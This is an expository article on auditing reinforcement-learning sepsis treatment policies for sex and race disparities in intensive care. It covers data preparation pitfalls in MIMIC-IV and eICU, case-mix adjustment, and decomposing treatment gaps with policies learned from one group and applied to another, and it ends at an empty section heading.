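# Auditing learned clinical treatment policies for differences in care by sex and race

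## Learned treatment policies and what an audit compares

A learned treatment policy is a rule, fitted to hospital records, that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment. Researchers usually build such policies hoping to find better treatment than clinicians now give, and many of the examples come from intensive care. The same tools can also help check whether hospitals treat women and men, or patients of different races, alike when they are equally ill. For example, if a woman with septic shock got no vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) in a given hour of her stay, an auditor cannot observe whether a man in the same recorded state would have got one. The auditor can only use the records of many other patients to estimate what clinicians usually did in that situation, and compare the estimate with what they did for her.

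Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. In septic shock, the circulation is also failing and the risk of death is higher. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the 2026 edition of the international guidelines by Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, reports about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths a year. Besides treating the infection, clinicians support blood pressure with intravenous fluid and vasopressors. The guidelines suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then a vasopressor if the pressure stays low, with an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure. Both treatments can do harm. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and high vasopressor doses are associated with heart complications.

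Prescott and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for giving fluids first, then vasopressors, as very low. They cite a multicentre trial, CLOVERS, that found no difference in deaths at 90 days between early and delayed vasopressors. Two competent clinicians can therefore start vasopressors at different times for the same patient. Sepsis is worth auditing because this discretion allows treatment to vary with something other than illness. It also means there is often no agreed right answer against which to judge a decision.

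### State, action, reward and policy

These audits use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The standard historical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital and divided each stay into four-hour steps.

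A *state* is the recorded description of a patient at one moment. The AI Clinician's states were based on 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses. A clustering algorithm sorted every four-hour record into one of 750 groups of similar records, and two patients are "in the same state" when their records fall into the same group. The state leaves out anything those variables don't record. For example, a doctor at the bedside can see mottled skin and an ashen appearance, which the sepsis guidelines list among the signs of unstable shock, but the algorithm had no data on either.

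An *action* is a treatment choice, and the *recorded action* is the choice that the record shows clinicians made. Komorowski and colleagues reduced the choice to five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions. Level 1 means that none was given, and the other four levels are quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose in the four hours (µg per kg per minute) |
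|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The woman in the opening question belongs, or nearly belongs, in one of the five cells with vasopressor level 1. If her nurse started the drug in the third hour of a four-hour step, the whole step counts as treated, so the data don't show the two hours without it.

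A *reward* is a number that measures how good a result is. The AI Clinician's reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives the treatment, or the probability of each treatment, for a patient in a given state. The notation π(a | s) means the probability of action a in state s. Clinicians' habits also form a policy. If they gave no vasopressor in 40% of the steps that patients spent in some state, then π(no vasopressor | s) = 0.4 for that state.

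For each action a in each state s, the algorithm estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward expected after taking that action and then following the policy, with later rewards discounted (here by a factor of 0.99 per step). The AI Clinician's policy takes the action with the highest Q among those that clinicians used reasonably often in that state. On records from 128 other hospitals, it would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under clinicians, and it recommended less fluid on average.

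The grid is still in use. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) has 25 actions and 48 state variables. Other papers define the problem differently, and the definition determines which questions an auditor can ask. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) uses one-hour steps, and the only choice at each step is whether to start vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor. All the patients were already on norepinephrine, the first-line drug, so the policy does not apply to a woman who got no vasopressor at all.

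The state may also include sex. Tan and colleagues list gender among their state variables, so a man and a woman can never be in exactly the same state. "The same recorded state" then has to mean the same in everything except sex. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by listing gender and ethnicity as patient attributes, separate from the clinical features.

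### Imitation policies and optimised policies

Researchers fit an *imitation policy* to reproduce what clinicians usually do for a given patient, whether or not that is best. They fit an *optimised policy* to maximise a stated reward, such as survival.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to imitate clinicians' decisions. The researcher trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, treating that action as the correct answer. The method needs no reward or outcome data. If clinicians were slow to start vasopressors in some kind of patient, a model that imitates them well will be slow in the same way.

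Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same records to try to infer what clinicians were aiming for. It searches for a reward function under which the clinicians' policy has an expected reward at least as high as any other policy's. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward then produces a policy that imitates the clinicians. In principle, an auditor could learn more from this than from cloning, for example that clinicians seemed content with a lower blood pressure in one group. However, many different rewards fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere trivially does), so the result depends on what else the researcher requires of the reward. The classical version also assumes that clinicians were acting close to optimally, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, is often untrue because expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary.

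Offline reinforcement learning produces optimised policies. The researcher fixes the reward in advance, and the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises it using only stored records, without trying treatments on patients. The AI Clinician is one such policy. The policy the algorithm finds depends heavily on the reward, as Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) showed in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. With a reward for survival only, their algorithm rated 69.9% of clinicians' actions as significantly worse than its own choice. For the same patients, adding a reward for short-term improvement lowered the share to 64.0% and the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 mL per four hours.

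An imitation policy predicts usual care, so a departure from it is not necessarily worse care. Suppose that a policy fitted to men's care gives a probability of 0.7 that a woman would receive some vasopressor, and she received none. Three in ten men in her state would also have received none, so her case alone is not evidence of a difference. A shortfall across thousands of women would be evidence of one, but it would not show that the women were worse off, because the men may have had too much. A trial that Prescott and colleagues review suggests that this is a real possibility. Among 2,463 patients aged 65 or older, those whose doctors accepted a lower blood pressure got less vasopressor, and 41.0% of them died within 90 days, against 43.8% under usual care.

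An auditor who compares care with an optimised policy is not necessarily comparing it with the best treatment, because "optimised" describes only how the policy was produced. Liu and colleagues found that a learned policy can lean against aggressive treatment because its states group sicker patients with healthier ones. Sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often, so grouping them this way makes the treatment look harmful.

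*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of clot-preventing drugs in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, identified a related error. One optimised policy appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). The reward was based on patients' disability three months later, which depends largely on how ill they were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predicted by patients' initial condition, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

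Newer work on sepsis is more careful but still has weaknesses. The rule learned by Kalimouttou and colleagues recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. The odds of death were lower when care had matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81), but the association lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. Nobody had tested the rule on patients prospectively. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) sees this problem across the field, because a good score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care. An auditor who marks clinicians down for departing from an optimised policy therefore needs separate evidence that the policy is right.

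### Two objects of audit, four comparisons

An audit can examine either the care that clinicians gave in the past or what a learned policy would recommend for future patients. In the first case, the policy is a tool for measuring past care and need not be intended for use at the bedside. Kalimouttou and colleagues did the second kind of check when they compared their rule's recommendations by sex, race and age and found no significant differences. Such a result clears the rule on that point but does not show whether clinicians had been starting vasopressin even-handedly.

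The two objects are easy to confuse because the same policy can be part of both. For example, an imitation policy might be fitted to the records of a hospital where women got less vasopressor than equally ill men. If sex is among its inputs, the policy will predict less vasopressor for women, which accurately describes past care. If the same policy were used to advise on new patients, it would recommend less for women than for equally ill men.

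Auditors have four comparisons to choose from:

- **One group's policy, another group's patients:** learn a policy from men's care, apply it to women's records, and compare the result with the women's recorded actions, as Jeong and colleagues propose.
- **One shared policy:** learn or choose a single policy for everyone, and measure how far each group's recorded care departs from it.
- **One changed field:** keep a patient's record as it is, change only the sex or race entry, and see whether the policy's recommendation changes.
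- **Outcomes by group:** estimate how each group would fare under the policy from records of care given under another, which is known as off-policy evaluation.

None of the four settles which gaps are unfair, since equal treatment, equal benefit and equal outcomes, as Zhao notes, imply different policies.

### Case mix, and why a raw gap settles nothing

Counting how many women and how many men got a vasopressor can't show whether clinicians were even-handed, because the two groups may differ in *case mix*, the distribution of illness, age and other clinical characteristics within a group. Even-handed clinicians will treat groups with different case mixes differently. Jeong and colleagues plotted the raw doses in one intensive-care database and found that female patients generally got less, but case mix could account for that difference.

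In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women are in severe shock. Clinicians give a vasopressor to 80% of severe cases and 10% of the rest, regardless of sex, so 380 men and 240 women get one. The raw gap is 14 percentage points, even though men and women in the same condition are equally likely to be treated.

Comparing raw rates can also miss a real difference in care. Suppose instead that 500 of the women are in severe shock, and that clinicians treat only 66% of them and the usual 10% of the others. Then 380 women get a vasopressor, the same number as the men. The raw rates are identical, even though severely ill women go untreated far more often than severely ill men.

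Case mix includes age and body weight as well as severity. Prescott and colleagues suggest a lower pressure target, 60 to 65 mm Hg, for patients aged 65 or older, so a group with more patients that age should need less vasopressor even if every clinician follows the guidelines. For fluid dosed at 30 mL per kilogram, a 60 kg patient should receive 1.8 litres and an 80 kg patient 2.4 litres. The AI Clinician's grid measures fluid in total millilitres, not millilitres per kilogram, so the lighter patient can be placed in a lower cell after receiving the same care, and women are on average lighter than men.

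An auditor therefore has to compare patients who are alike in these respects, or adjust for their differences. The treatment gap that remains is the *unexplained difference*. It is better evidence of bias than the raw gap, but does not prove it by itself, because the adjustment can only use recorded information. If the clinicians who withheld the vasopressor saw something at the bedside that they did not record, the woman and the man in "the same recorded state" were not equally ill.

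## Preparing the records, the groups and the treatment variables

Before fitting any model, researchers choose which patients to include, how to sort them into groups, how to fill in missing data and how to measure a dose. These choices partly determine whether a woman and a man count as being in the same recorded state. Any of these choices can create a false difference in treatment or hide a real one.

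### The databases

Much of this research uses two American databases that are free to approved researchers. MIMIC-IV comes from one teaching hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people from 2008 to 2022, including vital signs, laboratory results, drug infusions and deaths up to a year after discharge. The curators deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values may remain. To protect privacy, they shifted each patient's dates and gave only a three-year window for the true year, so an auditor often can't tell whether a patient's care came before or after a change in the guidelines.

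Even-handed care at this hospital would be weak evidence of even-handed care at others. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, notes that the shares of different non-White groups among the dataset's patients are 45% to 75% lower than in the surrounding community, and that low-income and uninsured patients are also under-represented. Data from a single hospital also can't show differences between hospitals. If Black patients in a region more often go to hospitals that start vasopressors late, they will get later treatment even if every hospital treats its own patients alike.

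The other database, eICU, covers 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, only 19 of them teaching hospitals. Its records are uneven. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) report in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* that 56 of the hospitals have no data in the drug infusion table, which includes vasopressors, and another 34 have data for at most a fifth of their stays. A patient with no record there may still have received the drug. If an auditor counts missing records as no treatment, and Black patients are concentrated in the hospitals with empty tables, Black patients will seem to get fewer vasopressors. The separate medication table is a poor substitute because it lists orders, which staff may not have carried out. It is safer to leave out hospitals without infusion records and report how that changes the mix of patients.

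### Who enters the cohort

Jeong and colleagues built their MIMIC-IV cohort from patients who met Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score. That score grades the failure of six organ systems. The researchers kept only adults whose first intensive-care unit was the medical one, because sepsis after surgery can have different causes and treatment. They used each patient's first visit and dropped stays under 12 hours and patients who went more than six hours without recorded vital signs. That left 9,306 patients.

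Each of these rules can remove more patients from one group than from another. The SOFA score is a particular problem because it partly measures treatment, with patients getting points for being on a vasopressor. Researchers also commonly count a missing test as normal. If clinicians withhold vasopressors from some women with sepsis, or don't order the blood test that would show liver failure, those women score lower, and some fall below the threshold and are excluded from the audit. The score also uses the same creatinine cut-offs for both sexes, although women on average have less muscle and so lower creatinine for the same kidney function.

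The definition of onset can hide delays. Researchers usually date a suspected infection from when clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. A man and a woman might both become septic at noon, but his doctors suspect infection at one o'clock and hers at four. If each patient gets a vasopressor three hours after the suspicion, both waited three hours in the data, although he waited four hours from falling ill and she waited seven.

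Minimum-stay rules exclude patients who died or left quickly. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, began with first stays of between 12 hours and 10 days, then required at least 24 hours of records, which reduced the sample from 45,768 stays to 43,005. This loss would be serious for a study of vasopressor timing, because clinicians make most of the relevant decisions on the first day. Including only each patient's first stay keeps the observations independent of one another, but it excludes readmissions, which may result from earlier poor care.

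Clinicians select who reaches intensive care before researchers apply any selection rules. In an earlier version of MIMIC-IV, women accounted for 52.2% of hospital admissions but 44.2% of intensive-care stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Differences in case mix could explain this gap. Patients' ages on arrival also differ by race. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) reports that the median age of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV was 60 for African-American patients and 67 for White patients.

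The same study found a wider gap in Australia and New Zealand, where Indigenous patients had a median age of 51, compared with 67 for the majority. About 39% of Indigenous patients were on a ventilator, compared with 31% of the majority. But the two groups had nearly equal average scores on APACHE III, another measure of severity (51.6 and 50.7). APACHE gives points for age, so the younger group must on average have been sicker in other respects to reach a similar score. An auditor who matched patients on the total score alone would be comparing people with different illnesses.

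If doctors send women to intensive care only when the women are severely ill, the intensive care records will include few moderately ill women to compare with moderately ill men. The records also will not cover the delay in admission, so care before admission needs a separate study.

### Sex, race and combined groups

The sex field is nearly complete but may be inaccurate for some patients. MIMIC-IV records it as "administrative gender", with one of two values for almost everyone, and only 177 stays in eICU have another or unknown entry. For a transgender patient, the entry may not match the physiology that affects drug doses and test results.

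Race is harder, partly because patients do not always report their own. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, cite cases in which clinicians and receptionists assigned it. When the researchers linked the primary-care records of 5.86 million Americans to census data, they found race and ethnicity missing from the health record for 19.3% of patients and different from the census for 8.0%. Disagreement was lowest for White, Black and Asian patients and highest for American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. The errors affected estimated group differences in all 50 health outcomes the team examined. Intensive-care records may be better or worse, but there is no reason to assume they are free of such errors.

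Random errors of this kind usually shrink a real gap. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which health records identified 70.9% of the people who described themselves as Black and correctly classified 98.8% of those who did not. Suppose that 10% of patients are Black, and that clinicians treat 50% of them and 60% of everyone else. With those error rates, about 13% of the patients recorded as Black are not Black, and some Black patients are counted in the other group. The recorded treatment rates are then 51.3% and 59.7%, which reduces the measured gap from 10 percentage points to 8.4.

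Self-reported race is the usual standard, but it isn't always the most relevant measure. If clinicians treat patients differently based on the race they perceive, the race a clerk recorded by sight may be closer to what influenced the decision. An auditor needs to know whether the race field contains self-reports, clerks' observations or, as in many databases, both.

A patient can also have more than one recorded race. *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity* compared repeat emergency visits within 42 Michigan hospitals and found that 1.7% of adults had different entries on different visits, as the University of Michigan reports in *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?* The same problem arises in MIMIC-IV, which stores ethnicity in its admissions table, according to MIT's documentation, so each admission has its own entry. The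 auditor has to pick a rule, such as using the most frequent entry or the one from the stay under study.

*See Me, Believe Me* (2024), which used the older MIMIC-III database, recoded entries such as "Asian – Vietnamese" as "Asian" and dropped patients whose race was unknown, multiple, "other", declined or impossible to obtain. Dropping the same groups from MIMIC-IV would remove many patients. Brown University's *dataset demographics*, which puts Hispanic, Latino and Portuguese patients in a single group, counts 23,448 hospital patients as "Unknown/Other", about one in ten. Dropping patients of unknown race is risky because the sickest patients may be the least able to answer questions about themselves.

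Merging small groups can hide opposite patterns within them, but keeping them separate can quickly leave too few patients for reliable estimates. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) split its MIMIC-IV patients by type of admission, which left 2,155 Black patients among emergency admissions but only 17 among urgent ones. If clinicians treated about half of those 17, the 95% margin of error on the treatment rate would be roughly 24 percentage points either way.

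The same problem limits the study of combined groups, such as Black women. These groups matter because a difference that affects only one combination looks smaller when the auditor compares patients by sex and race separately. In a hypothetical hospital with equal numbers of men and women, 10% of each sex is Black, and clinicians treat 45% of Black women and 60% of everyone else. Black women's treatment rate is 15 percentage points lower than everyone else's, but the gap is only 1.5 points between women and men and 7.5 points between Black and other patients.

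Souligne and Subbian (April 2026) tested how much such combinations add in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*. They applied Fairlogue, their software for comparing a model's errors across combined groups, to models that predict bleeding in people taking antidepressants and stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The gaps were larger between combined groups than between groups defined by race or sex alone. In the stroke task, for example, the share of actual strokes that the model correctly predicted differed by 1.8 percentage points between racial groups, 3.2 between men and women, and 9.4 between groups defined by both.

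The researchers then estimated how large the gaps would be if group membership were random, and most of the observed gaps were no larger than that. There were exceptions in the bleeding task, where one summary measure averaged between 0.14 and 0.315, above the tolerance of 0.10 that they had set, but the confidence intervals for the groups' error rates still overlapped substantially.

Some of the widening is arithmetic, because the rate for all women is an average of the rates for Black women, White women and others. The range between the highest and lowest combined groups therefore can't be narrower than the gap between women and men. Chance widens the range further when groups are small, though a gap that chance could produce may still be real. The bleeding study, for example, had 183 Asian participants. At the average rate, they would have had about ten bleeds in total, too few to detect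 anything but a very large difference. Fairlogue's results also concern predictions of illness, and treatment policies may behave differently. An audit of treatment can easily include a similar check by shuffling the group labels many times among patients of similar severity and counting how often a gap as large as the observed one appears.

### Filling in the patient's state

A policy needs a value for every variable at every step, but clinicians don't measure everything every hour. Jeong and colleagues filled the gaps by carrying the last value forward and by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between two measurements. They used the average for steps before a patient's first measurement. Meng and colleagues carried values backward as well as forward.

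The method used to fill gaps between tests can change who looks undertreated. Suppose a woman's lactate, a sign of poor circulation, is 2 at six in the morning and 6 at two in the afternoon, with no test in between. Carrying the first value forward gives 2 at ten o'clock, so a decision to withhold a vasopressor looks reasonable. Interpolation gives 4, which makes the same decision look worse, but it uses a result her doctors didn't have yet. Backward filling has the same problem. If clinicians tested men every four hours and women every eight, carrying values forward would make women's deterioration appear later in the data and hide undertreatment.

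In MIMIC-III, how often staff take measurements differs between demographic groups. The decision to test is also informative. Barlas cites research at two Boston hospitals in which the ordering and timing of laboratory tests predicted survival better than the results did. Researchers can add the time since the last test to the state, which helps a model distinguish stale values from recent ones. However, if clinicians test one group less because they take its symptoms less seriously, adjusting for test frequency will remove part of the difference that the audit is meant to measure.

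Some measurements are also less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin, and tends to read too high in patients with dark skin. The more accurate measurement, SaO₂, requires a sample of arterial blood. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden hypoxaemia as an SaO₂ below 88% while the oximeter shows more than 88%. It cites a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues, which found that when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, SaO₂ was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

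A Black patient is therefore more likely to be short of oxygen than a White patient with the same oximeter reading. If clinicians act on the reading, they will treat the two alike, and an audit that matches patients on it will find no difference even though more Black patients went without oxygen they needed. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the error had little effect on who went on a ventilator, but it still makes the recorded state inaccurate. Using only arterial samples avoids the error but limits the audit to patients whose doctors ordered them. In eICU's table of continuous vital signs, the oximeter readings are in a column named "sao2", so they are easy to mistake for arterial measurements.

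Other information in the state can reveal a patient's race even when race itself is left out. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted explicit mentions of race from nursing notes for about 28,000 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,000 at Columbia University's hospital in New York, then trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 on the MIMIC-III notes and 0.78 on the Columbia notes. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so guessing would score 0.5. Forty-two physicians could not identify race accurately from the same notes.

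Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia and diabetes. Others suggested differences in care or attention. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness pointed to White patients, although staff should look for these signs in everyone. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues found that models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced existing bias in treatment decisions. So an auditor can't make a policy blind to race by deleting the race column, or confirm that it is blind by having doctors read the inputs.

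### Measuring the treatment

The choice of dose unit can by itself create a sex gap. The table compares a 60 kg woman with an 80 kg man, using the fluid levels from the AI Clinician's grid.

| What clinicians gave | How the auditor measures it | Woman, 60 kg | Man, 80 kg | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine, 0.10 µg per kg per minute | µg per minute | 6 | 8 | She gets 25% less |
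| Norepinephrine, 8 µg per minute | µg per kg per minute | 0.133 | 0.10 | She gets 33% more |
| Fluid, 7.5 mL per kg over four hours | total mL | 450 (level 4) | 600 (level 5) | She is one level lower |

In each row the clinicians followed one rule for both patients. Neither unit is always correct, but the auditor should know how the hospital prescribes the drug and report the results in both units. Jeong and colleagues found that women generally got less vasopressor, but they don't give the unit for the doses. If the doses were totals, differences in weight could explain some or all of the gap. Their state includes weight, so a fitted policy could adjust for it, but the raw comparison does not.

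Dividing by weight only helps if the recorded weight is right. If the 60 kg woman's weight is missing and a researcher fills in the eICU average of 83.9 kg, her 6 µg per minute becomes 0.07 µg per kg per minute instead of 0.10. Recorded weights can also be estimates, or include litres of fluid the patient received before anyone weighed them.

Doses of different vasopressors need a common scale. Jeong and colleagues convert each drug to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine by dividing phenylephrine by 10 and dopamine by 100, and multiplying vasopressin by 2.5. In the usual units, vasopressin at 0.04 units per minute adds 0.1 µg per kg per minute to the total. It adds the same amount at any body weight, although a lighter patient receives more of the drug per kilogram. If doctors add vasopressin earlier for one sex, the size of the measured gap between the sexes will depend on the conversion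 factor for vasopressin. The researchers' list of vasopressors does not include epinephrine, so a patient who got only that drug would count as receiving no vasopressor.

Sorting doses into levels discards more detail. On the AI Clinician's grid, 0.21 and 0.23 µg per kg per minute are different actions, while 0.5 and 1.0 are the same one. If severely ill men typically got 0.9 and equally ill women 0.6, both doses would fall in the top level and the audit would miss the difference. Using exact doses avoids this, but they are harder to predict, and a few extreme values can dominate the average.

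Hourly steps show delays that are lost in four-hour steps, but they depend on accurate times. Barlas notes that nurses at the Boston hospital often chart a 04:23 observation as 04:00. Suppose a nurse starts norepinephrine at 04:10, the patient's blood pressure recovers, and the nurse charts the 04:23 reading at 04:00. The data then show clinicians giving the drug to someone whose pressure was already normal. Kalimouttou and colleagues' survival result was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, so an auditor should check whether a treatment gap appears with more than one step length.

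### What to document

An audit should report these choices in enough detail for someone else to repeat them:

- the database version, and any hospitals without usable treatment records;
- how many patients of each sex and race every entry rule removed, and how the researchers dated the onset of sepsis;
- who recorded race, how the auditor handled conflicting, merged and unknown entries, and the size of every combined group;
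- how often staff measured each state variable in each group, how researchers filled the gaps, and whether the filling used later results;
- which oxygen measurement the state contains, and whether it includes clinical notes;
- the dose unit, the source of body weights, the drug conversions, the cut-offs between levels and the time step;
- whether the main gap changes under reasonable alternatives to these choices.

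## Applying a policy learned from one group to another group's patients

An auditor can use a policy learned from men's care to estimate how clinicians would have treated a hospital's women if they had followed their usual practice for men. The idea predates machine learning. *Using the Peters–Belson method to measure health care disparities* (2005) describes a regression method that does this for one outcome per person and is also used to assess wage discrimination. The researcher fits a model to the advantaged group, then uses it to predict what each member of the minority group would have received as a member of the advantaged group. The paper applies the method to racial differences in cancer screening among American women. A treatment policy extends the method to care that changes from hour to hour.

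### The procedure

Call the group that supplies the policy A and the other group B. For a yes-or-no treatment, such as any vasopressor, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Set aside some of A's patients at random and fit an imitation policy to the care of the rest. All of one patient's time steps should stay on the same side of the split, because consecutive hours are often nearly identical.
2. Apply the policy to the A patients who were set aside. Check that the treatment rate it predicts matches their recorded rate, both overall and at each level of severity.
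3. Apply the policy to B's recorded states. For each state s it gives π_A(s), the probability that an A patient in that state would be treated.
4. Subtract B's recorded action a, which is 1 if the patient was treated and 0 if not, and average the differences.

The result is the unexplained difference:

> U(A→B) = mean over B's states of [π_A(s) − a]

A positive value means B's patients were treated less often than A's patients usually were in the same recorded states. For a dose, π_A(s) is the average dose the policy predicts and a is the recorded dose.

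A plain average over states gives more weight to long stays. A patient with 72 hourly records counts twelve times as much as one who died after six hours. If the early hours matter most, it is better to average within each patient first, or to limit the comparison to a fixed period after onset.

The policy also maps B's measurements to treatments as if they came from A's patients. Because women's creatinine is typically lower, a policy learned from men will underestimate how sick a woman with failing kidneys is. It may then predict too little treatment for her, which would hide a real shortfall in her care.

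### Splitting the gap into two parts

In an invented hospital, 1,000 men and 1,000 women have septic shock, which is either moderate or severe.

| | Men | Men given a vasopressor | Women | Women given a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 600 | 20% | 800 | 15% |
| Severe | 400 | 70% | 200 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 24% |

The recorded treatment rates are 40% for men and 24% for women, a raw gap of 16 percentage points. The policy learned from men consists of their treatment rates for moderate cases (20%) and severe cases (70%). Applied to the women, it predicts treatment for 160 of the 800 moderate cases and 140 of the 200 severe ones, or 30% overall. Case mix therefore accounts for 10 of the 16 points. The other 6, the difference between the predicted 30% and the recorded 24%, are unexplained.

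This is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which social scientists have long used to study gaps in pay and death rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace it to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa and to two 1973 papers on wages by the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca. In the notation used here, it adds and subtracts the same quantity, the mean of π_A over B's states:

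> mean of a in A − mean of a in B
> = [mean of a in A − mean of π_A(s) over B's states] + [mean of π_A(s) over B's states − mean of a in B]

The first bracket is the explained part, 40 − 30 = 10. The second is the unexplained part, 30 − 24 = 6, which equals U(A→B). The original economic versions used linear regression, but the identity holds for any model, including a neural network. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) extends the decomposition to more general models. As its title suggests, an auditor who divides the 10 points among lactate, age and other variables may credit the wrong ones.

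Reversing the comparison splits the gap differently. The policy learned from women treats 15% of moderately ill patients and 60% of severely ill ones. It predicts treatment for 90 of the 600 moderately ill men and 240 of the 400 severely ill men, or 33% overall. The men's recorded rate was 40%, so 7 points of the gap are now unexplained and 9 are due to case mix.

The two answers differ because the sex gap is 5 points in moderate shock and 10 points in severe shock. Applying the men's policy to the women averages those gaps over the women's case mix: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. Applying the women's policy to the men averages them over the men's case mix, which includes more severe cases: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Oaxaca and Sierminska describe two ways Kitagawa handled this. One averages the two groups' case mixes and treatment rates, which here gives 6.5 points unexplained and 9.5 explained. The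 other reports three parts: 9 points from case mix, 6 from treatment rates, and 1 from the combination of the two. The combination adds a point because men are more often severely ill and the sex gap is wider among the severely ill.

A one-point discrepancy is harmless, but applying the men's policy to women and the women's policy to men can also give opposite answers about which group gets less treatment. Suppose that clinicians treat 25% of moderately ill women and 60% of severely ill women, while the men's rates stay at 20% and 70%. The men's policy then predicts 30% for the women, who actually got 32%, so women seem to get slightly more than men in the same condition. The women's policy predicts 39% for the men, who got 40%, so women seem to get slightly less. Both calculations are correct, but a single average can't show that women are treated more often than men when moderately ill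 and less often when severely ill.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real intensive-care data. They compared deaths, not treatments, between men and women in 139 subsets of patients. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of the explained or the unexplained part in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables of data, it did so in 76. Most of these reversals could have been noise, but 2 of those with linear regression and 19 of those with TabPFN were statistically significant at the 5% level.

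In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference group, it explained −0.7 points, meaning that the men's condition should have made their death rate slightly lower. Neither the −0.7 figure nor the 3.5-point gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, a researcher who had run only the first analysis would have concluded that the men arrived sicker.

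Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions. A treatment audit should also report the differences at each level of severity. Applying the men's policy to the women is the most direct way to tell whether these particular women got less treatment than they would have under the men's pattern of care. But the result isn't the causal effect of being a woman. In *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, Flachaire and Picard (2025) note that the formula has the same form as a standard estimate of a treatment effect, but that group membership is not a treatment.

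### Probabilities, not most likely actions

Many imitation policies can output either a probability for each action or only the most likely action, and the comparison requires the probabilities. In the invented hospital, 20% of men in moderate shock and 70% of men in severe shock get a vasopressor, so the most likely action for a man is no vasopressor in moderate shock and a vasopressor in severe shock. A policy that always takes the most likely action would treat all 200 severely ill women and none of the others, or 20% of women. Since 24% of the women got the drug, they would appear to be overtreated by 4 percentage points, when they were actually undertreated by 6.

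Comparing overall treatment rates among the men would not catch the mistake. The same policy would treat all 400 severely ill men and no one else, which matches the men's recorded rate of 40%. The check in step 2 therefore has to cover each level of severity separately.

### The sepsis study that proposed the comparison

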